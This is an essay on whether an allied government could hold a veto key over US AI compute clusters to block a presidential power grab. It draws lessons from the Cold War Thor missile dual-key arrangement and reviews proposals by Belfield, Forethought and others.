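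If an allied government held a key that the largest American clusters needed to run, a president who wanted to use them to seize power would need that ally's cooperation. The idea could apply to any country, but in practice it mostly concerns the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent in October 2025, with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union.

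### Plans that would give allies a say

No published plan seems to give a single ally exactly this kind of key. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would share the cost of training frontier models. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Washington would probably inform or consult its allies, but they would not have "explicit decision-making rights". Belfield expected the American government to reject voting because it might be outvoted.

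Under that plan, an ally that objected could complain or withdraw. Withdrawing would deprive the project of money, talent and perhaps chips, but the existing machines would keep running, so it would work about as slowly as cutting off Thor's spare parts. Belfield also describes chips that begin a training run only after every party has approved it, which is "akin to distributing a veto", but he presents them mainly as a way to make smuggled chips useless, not as a check on Washington.

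Abecassis and colleagues instead want medium-sized economies to build frontier AI together, mostly on computers in their own countries. This would make the members less dependent on American models but give them no shared control of American clusters. They would also still need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so the US government might have more control over their project than they would have over American clusters.

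The closest published plan to an allied key is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in case the American government tried to take over the data centres after creating AGI.

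The plan would also encrypt the models' weights and divide the key among the nine founders, any six of whom could unlock the weights together. One method, called Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and gives each founder one point. Five founders who combined their points would learn nothing about the key. The United States would need five allies to unlock a model, and any four allies could prevent it by refusing.

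The United States would still control most of the project's decisions, since its 52 per cent of the votes would be enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to the introduction to Forethought's series, the aim was to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily operations to the Americans.

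The kill switches are the least developed part of the plan. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use them alone, and the draft treaty at the end does not mention them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

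Another proposal would give a veto to rivals as well as allies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a mutual veto, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding licences. The paper describes regular use of the veto as unlikely. The veto is meant to give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

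| Proposal | Location of the clusters | What one ally could do |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States | Object or withdraw its support |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mostly the members' own countries | Nothing to American clusters |
| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Perhaps use a kill switch; with three others, block a major decision or keep weights locked |
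| *International Security Applications* | Each bloc's territory | Withhold licences, if its own bloc agreed |

### The ally would have the weaker position

The Thor record suggests that whichever side operates a shared system has the stronger veto. The RAF had the missiles, the crews and the stations, whereas the American veto depended on one officer with a key. American companies would run most of the AI clusters in the United States, so Washington would be in the RAF's position and its ally in the American officer's.

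This may be too pessimistic, because a good chip lock is much harder to defeat than Thor's key switch. A Thor officer kept his key at the launch site, where somebody could have taken it. The ally would make its digital signatures in its own country, so soldiers who seized an American data centre could not make them. If the lock worked as designed, it would matter much less who ran the machines.

But an American government would have months to look for a flaw in the lock, and might have helped to design it. *International Security Applications* suggests that each side make its own security processor and that every AI chip contain both. The chip would shut down if the processors' outputs differed, so nobody could get past the lock by exploiting a hidden weakness in just one of them. Both sides would still have to trust the sealed casing around the processors, or put one side's casing inside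 the other's. An ally would therefore have a better veto if it made part of the lock than if it only received a key.

The ally could also host some of the clusters, which would let it cut the power and send in its own police, much as the RAF could have stopped a launch on its own station. Forethought's milder plan would give each ally this control over the chips it keeps at home. But destroying those chips would not stop the American half of the project.

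### What the key would leave out

Britain's veto covered sixty Thor missiles, but SAC could have attacked the same targets with other weapons. An ally's key to AI compute could have the same weakness if the United States could use other chips instead. By Abecassis and colleagues' count, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of about 79,000. These figures come from a database of known clusters, so the true totals were probably higher.

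If a lock had covered 90 per cent of that American capacity, the unlocked tenth would have been equivalent to about 108,000 H100s. That would have been more compute than the other six countries had in total, and enough for a cluster of the size that frontier developers were using for training in 2025.

A ban on frontier training outside the shared project would close part of this gap. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, but this threshold does not cover running a model. Someone attempting a coup might not need to train anything, and nobody knows how many chips it would take to monitor a population or direct a fleet of drones with an existing model.

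The best argument for a partial lock is that a takeover might require AI at a very large scale, or models better than anyone else's. If so, locking the largest clusters would remove the most dangerous capability even if many smaller ones stayed unlocked. The argument is plausible while the best models keep improving quickly, but less plausible as older models become capable enough for a takeover.

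### How the veto could weaken

The American veto over Thor weakened in 1960, when the two governments stopped storing the warheads separately from the missiles so that the missiles could be fired in time. The rules and the American key stayed in place. The same need for speed led to American bombs being loaded on British Valiants at Marham during the Cuban crisis.

Operators of AI compute would probably ask for longer licences, or for a stock of licences signed in advance in case the connection failed. The armed forces would want an exemption for systems they needed in war. Each request could be reasonable, but granting it would give a government more time to use the clusters after the ally had refused.

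In everyday use, speed may matter less for AI than it did for Thor, because computers can renew licences automatically and nobody would have to reach agreement within fifteen minutes for the clusters to run. In a crisis, though, an American government could argue that its defences were too important to depend on a foreign signature, and an ally that relied on those defences might agree.

Some changes meant to make the system more reliable would remove the veto. *International Security Applications* considers chips whose operating rules expire, perhaps after three months, unless all the approving countries sign new ones. To keep one country from using the threat of a shutdown as leverage, a majority, or even a single country, could extend the old rules. This may be a sensible compromise with many approvers, but with two there is no middle option. Either country can shut down the chips by refusing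 to sign if an extension needs both signatures, and loses that power if one signature is enough.

The same proposal discusses licences that would be valid with a signature from any one of several major states. This would protect users from a single hostile government, because a chip would stop only if all the states refused to sign. But it would also let Washington license its own clusters without the ally's consent. The ally would have a veto only if every state's signature were required.

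### What would have to stand behind the key-holder

An ally could station officials in American data centres and give them the right to stop work, but they would be as vulnerable as Thor's American officers, who had no coded lock to back them up. The officials could warn their government that something was wrong, but the government would need another way to act on the warning.

Forethought's kill switches would have a similar weakness if they worked by sending a signal, which the American government could block. Explosives or other devices inside the data centre might work without a connection, but the host could search for and disarm them. A licence that expires is better suited because the ally does not need to reach the chip to disable it. Encrypting the weights helps too, but mainly before the members have unlocked them for use.

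A stronger lock would also be more dangerous when it failed, as General Lemnitzer warned about coded locks in 1962. An allied key would give America's enemies another target. They could shut down American clusters by attacking the signing office in the ally's capital, and that office might be less well protected than the data centres.

Backup offices would reduce this risk. The United States could also keep some computers outside the lock for emergencies. It would then have to agree on the size of that reserve with an ally that had good reason to be suspicious.

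### Whether an ally would dare to refuse

Macmillan asked Kennedy before offering to immobilise the Thors, though he probably did not need American permission. Thatcher's government feared damaging relations with Washington, so it did not ask for a key to the American cruise missiles. An ally that refused to renew the licences for American clusters would risk a much worse quarrel.

The ally might also lose access to AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fable 5 had been out for three days. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems.

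European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit soon afterwards but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the order. They may have had good diplomatic reasons, or may have expected the companies to settle the matter with Washington. But if allies hesitated to raise the loss of a commercial product, they would probably find it much harder to shut down the clusters behind it.

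A government seizing power illegitimately would frighten its allies far more than an export order did, and they might refuse because their own safety was at stake. They could make refusal easier by agreeing in advance on what would trigger it, such as a president cancelling an election or defying a final court ruling. Several allies could act together so that Washington could not single one out for punishment. Allied leaders would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met, probably while American officials were telling them that it had not.

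An ally would also be much more willing to use a veto that did not shut down hospitals and banks. *International Security Applications* suggests applying a veto only to chips used for AI research and development, and letting chips that run approved models keep working. But a government could carry out a takeover with models it already had, on the chips that the veto did not cover.

### Where the comparison with Thor breaks down

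Launching a Thor was a single act that both governments could recognise. If either government refused, the missile stayed in its shelter and nothing else changed. An AI cluster runs continuously and handles thousands of jobs at once, most of them harmless. Refusing to let it run would do immediate damage, and the ally would find it hard to tell from outside which jobs were part of a coup.

The ally could also use its key as leverage in other negotiations. Holding a Thor key gave the United States little leverage over Britain in peacetime, because nobody wanted to launch. But a country that could stop American clusters at any time could demand better trade terms or access to new models. *International Security Applications* treats this leverage as a benefit for countries that are behind, but an American president would more likely see it as blackmail.

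Another difference is that the RAF could not have made a second Thor by copying a missile's software, whereas a government that obtained one unencrypted copy of an AI model could run it on any suitable chip. Its ally would then have to control enough of the world's chips to make the copy useless, not just those in the cluster it helped to lock.

Britain also held its veto over missiles on its own territory, with RAF police at the gate. An ally sharing control of AI compute would hold its key from abroad. The United States did this with Thor, but it was far stronger than Britain, owned the warheads and supplied the spare parts. Most allies would have no comparable leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea come closest because they make essential equipment or components for AI chips, and Forethought lists threats to withhold these supplies among the ways to persuade Washington to join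 its proposed project. Withholding them would limit future clusters more than existing ones.

The most important difference between Thor and shared control of AI compute is whom the key is meant to restrain. Britain and the United States both feared the Soviet Union, and each could usually trust the other's officers. The American veto depended heavily on RAF discipline and on Britain's wish to keep the alliance. A government trying to use AI compute to seize power might already have abandoned both discipline at home and good relations abroad, so an allied key would be needed most when the trust that protected Thor's keys was gone.

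Coded locks are a better precedent in this respect. Congress's advisers wanted them partly in case of a coup in a host country, so the locks had to work even after the trusted government had been overthrown. But the United States was putting those locks on its own weapons in weaker countries, whereas an ally would now be asking to put one on the strongest country's computers.

### Why Washington might accept a foreign key

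An American government might accept an allied key to get help it could not easily get elsewhere, which Belfield lists as money, chips, energy and talent. A shared project could also make other countries less afraid of a surprise attack, since the president would have trouble preparing one without the allies noticing. That argument would be stronger if allies had a real veto, because under Belfield's plan they might know about an attack but be unable to stop it.

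A president and Congress might also accept a foreign-held second key because they worried about what a future president would do with the clusters, since no successor could remove the lock alone. They could instead give the key to an American court or a committee of Congress. That would be far easier politically and would avoid giving a foreign government leverage over the economy. But a president who had already taken control of the courts or Congress could take that key too, whereas they could not take one held in London or Tokyo.

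The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how strongly the American government could object to shared control. Anthropic had resisted the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work.

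The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California had already found a parallel designation unlawful. After the appeals ruling, Anthropic said it was considering "all options, including further review", Huamani reported.

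If the Pentagon sees an American company's influence over its own product as a danger, it would surely worry more about a foreign government that could switch off the computers. But the ruling would not necessarily prevent a treaty. It concerned which suppliers the Pentagon could exclude, and the judges were considering a company that might interfere against the government's wishes, not an ally with an agreed right to refuse.

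The case also strengthens the argument for an outside check, because a company that tried to limit what the government did with its models lost defence business, and the court allowed it. People who fear an illegitimate seizure of power cannot assume that AI companies could prevent one.

*International Security Applications* offers a simple model of whether a government would keep such an agreement. It was designed for two rival blocs, but a rough version can be applied to a leader considering a takeover. Set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning by breaking it, *d* the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and *q* the chance that whoever breaks it first will win. Losing is also worth nothing. Keeping the agreement is better if:

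*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

If the value of winning, *W*, is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, breaking the agreement makes sense only if the chance of winning is above about 74 per cent. A leader who expected prison after leaving office might value winning much more. If *W* were 3, the threshold would fall to about 37 per cent. An allied key would then have to reduce the leader's chance of winning below 37 per cent, and it might not do so if there were a month's licences in reserve or a large stock of unlocked chips.

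Allied governments would have their own reasons to hesitate. Voters might hold them responsible for whatever the clusters did under licences they had renewed. Holding a key could also lead them to spend less on their own AI, leaving them more dependent on the country they were supposed to restrain. A mutual arrangement would be more dangerous still, because if Washington secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, it could refuse to sign licences for its ally's chips and be the only one left with working clusters.

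An ally would therefore do best to keep its own compute and ask for a key as well. The United States would probably resist a general power to stop its clusters, but might accept a narrower veto over unlocking new models, especially if several allies had to refuse together. It could still use models it had already unlocked, but would need its allies' agreement before using a more capable one.
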